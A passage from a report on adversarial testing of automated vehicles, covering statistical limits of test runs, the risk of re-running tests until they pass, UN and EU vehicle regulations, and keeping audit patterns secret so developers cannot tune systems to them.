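These bounds apply to an average over the conditions tested. Each combination of speed and lighting has only 25 simulated runs, which gives a bound of about 11%. Suppose a pattern works 10% of the time at 15 mph in low sun and never otherwise. The chance that all 25 runs in that condition are clean is 0.9²⁵, or about 7%, so the plan could miss the weakness. An attacker who knew about it could wait for low sun.

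The bound also applies only to the tested patterns. A vehicle that resists five patterns in 300 runs each may fail every time against a sixth. More repetitions reduce uncertainty about the tested patterns, but only new patterns and a wider search can reduce uncertainty about others. The team should therefore report a clean result as "no failures with these patterns under these conditions", not as a general failure rate under attack.

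Repeating a failed series until it passes makes the result misleading. If the failure rate is exactly 1%, a series of 300 runs has about a 5% chance of having no failures. A team that runs up to ten series and reports the first one with no failures has about a 40% chance of a pass without improving the vehicle. After a failure, the team should find the cause, correct it, and repeat the test with some patterns that the developers have not seen.

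### What current rules require

Vehicle rules leave most of these choices to manufacturers. The most direct cybersecurity requirement is in UN Regulation 155, under which a manufacturer must carry out appropriate and sufficient tests of its security measures before approval. The regulation doesn't single out learned models or prescribe a test with altered signs. But if a manufacturer's risk assessment identifies altered signs as a threat and relies on a particular defence, it would have to show that the defence works. The tests required therefore depend heavily on what the risk assessment includes.

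UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane-keeping systems and relies on Regulation 155 for cybersecurity. The track tests in Regulation 157 cover situations such as staying in lane and responding to an obstacle or a vehicle that cuts in. A system could pass these tests and still be vulnerable to false lane markings.

The new UN Regulation No. 185 on automated driving systems is broader. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), it covers level 3 and above and requires a "safety case", a structured argument that the vehicle is safe. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle forum adopted it on 24 June 2026. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July, and the regulation will take effect after six months unless more than a fifth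 of them object.

UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, are credible. But a session report in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* describes the rules as relying more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass criteria. They are therefore unlikely to prescribe a standard adversarial test. A manufacturer could include such tests in its safety case, and an assessor could question a case that left them out.

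A proposal before UN vehicle regulators would continue this approach. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it would require an "AI management system" and regulate AI through a company's processes instead of technical requirements. Such rules would remain useful when models change, but a company could follow an orderly process and still choose weak tests.

EU Regulation 2022/1426 allows for adversarial tests but does not clearly require them in its main articles and definitions. Its definition of operational safety includes hazards from false or missed detections, and from disturbances such as shadows or infrastructure. An altered sign can cause a missed detection, intentionally or not. The regulation also distinguishes between normal traffic, critical scenarios and component failures. An altered sign fits best under critical scenarios because no component has to fail.

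*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* adds rules for automated valet parking. The approval authority sets the pass criteria and can request additional scenarios within the conditions the system was designed for. It could presumably request a test with a misleading sign or floor marking in a car park, though other authorities might request different tests.

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles, including unsafe behaviour caused by errors in AI components. The specification is voluntary. A manufacturer can use it to organise evidence about a model's weaknesses, but following it does not replace the security tests that Regulation 155 requires.

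### When developers know the test

Publishing a test makes its results easier to reproduce and compare, but it also lets developers tune a system to pass. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a vehicle might react well to the standard dummies on a test track and less well to pedestrians in different clothes. The problem could be worse with adversarial patterns, because a developer can add the exact patterns to the training data, and the detector may then recognise them without getting better at handling new ones.

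They recommend keeping audit tests secret and using attacks that the developer did not use in training. Wong and colleagues instead propose a public leaderboard where researchers would submit attacks and more robust driving agents. Public competition could expose weaknesses that a small audit team would miss, but a high rank might partly reflect how well a developer had learned the leaderboard's particular roads and patches.

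Regulators could combine the two approaches by publishing the physical limits, measures and pass criteria while keeping the patterns, locations and exact timing secret. After each round, they could release the old patterns for research and create new ones for the next audit. Much better results on old patterns than on new ones would suggest that a vehicle had been tuned to the old ones. For example, if it passed all 300 runs with a published pattern but failed 12 of 300 with a new one of similar strength, the first result would deserve little weight.

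Keeping test patterns secret also has drawbacks. A manufacturer that fails a hidden test may reasonably ask whether the pattern was realistic, and outsiders can't reproduce the result to check it. The auditor could show the failed runs to the manufacturer under confidentiality, but would then have to retire those patterns. Fernández Llorca and colleagues note that EU market surveillance also allows authorities to buy and test vehicles already on sale. This would make it harder for a manufacturer to prepare a special version for the audit, although it could still tune its production software to leaked patterns.
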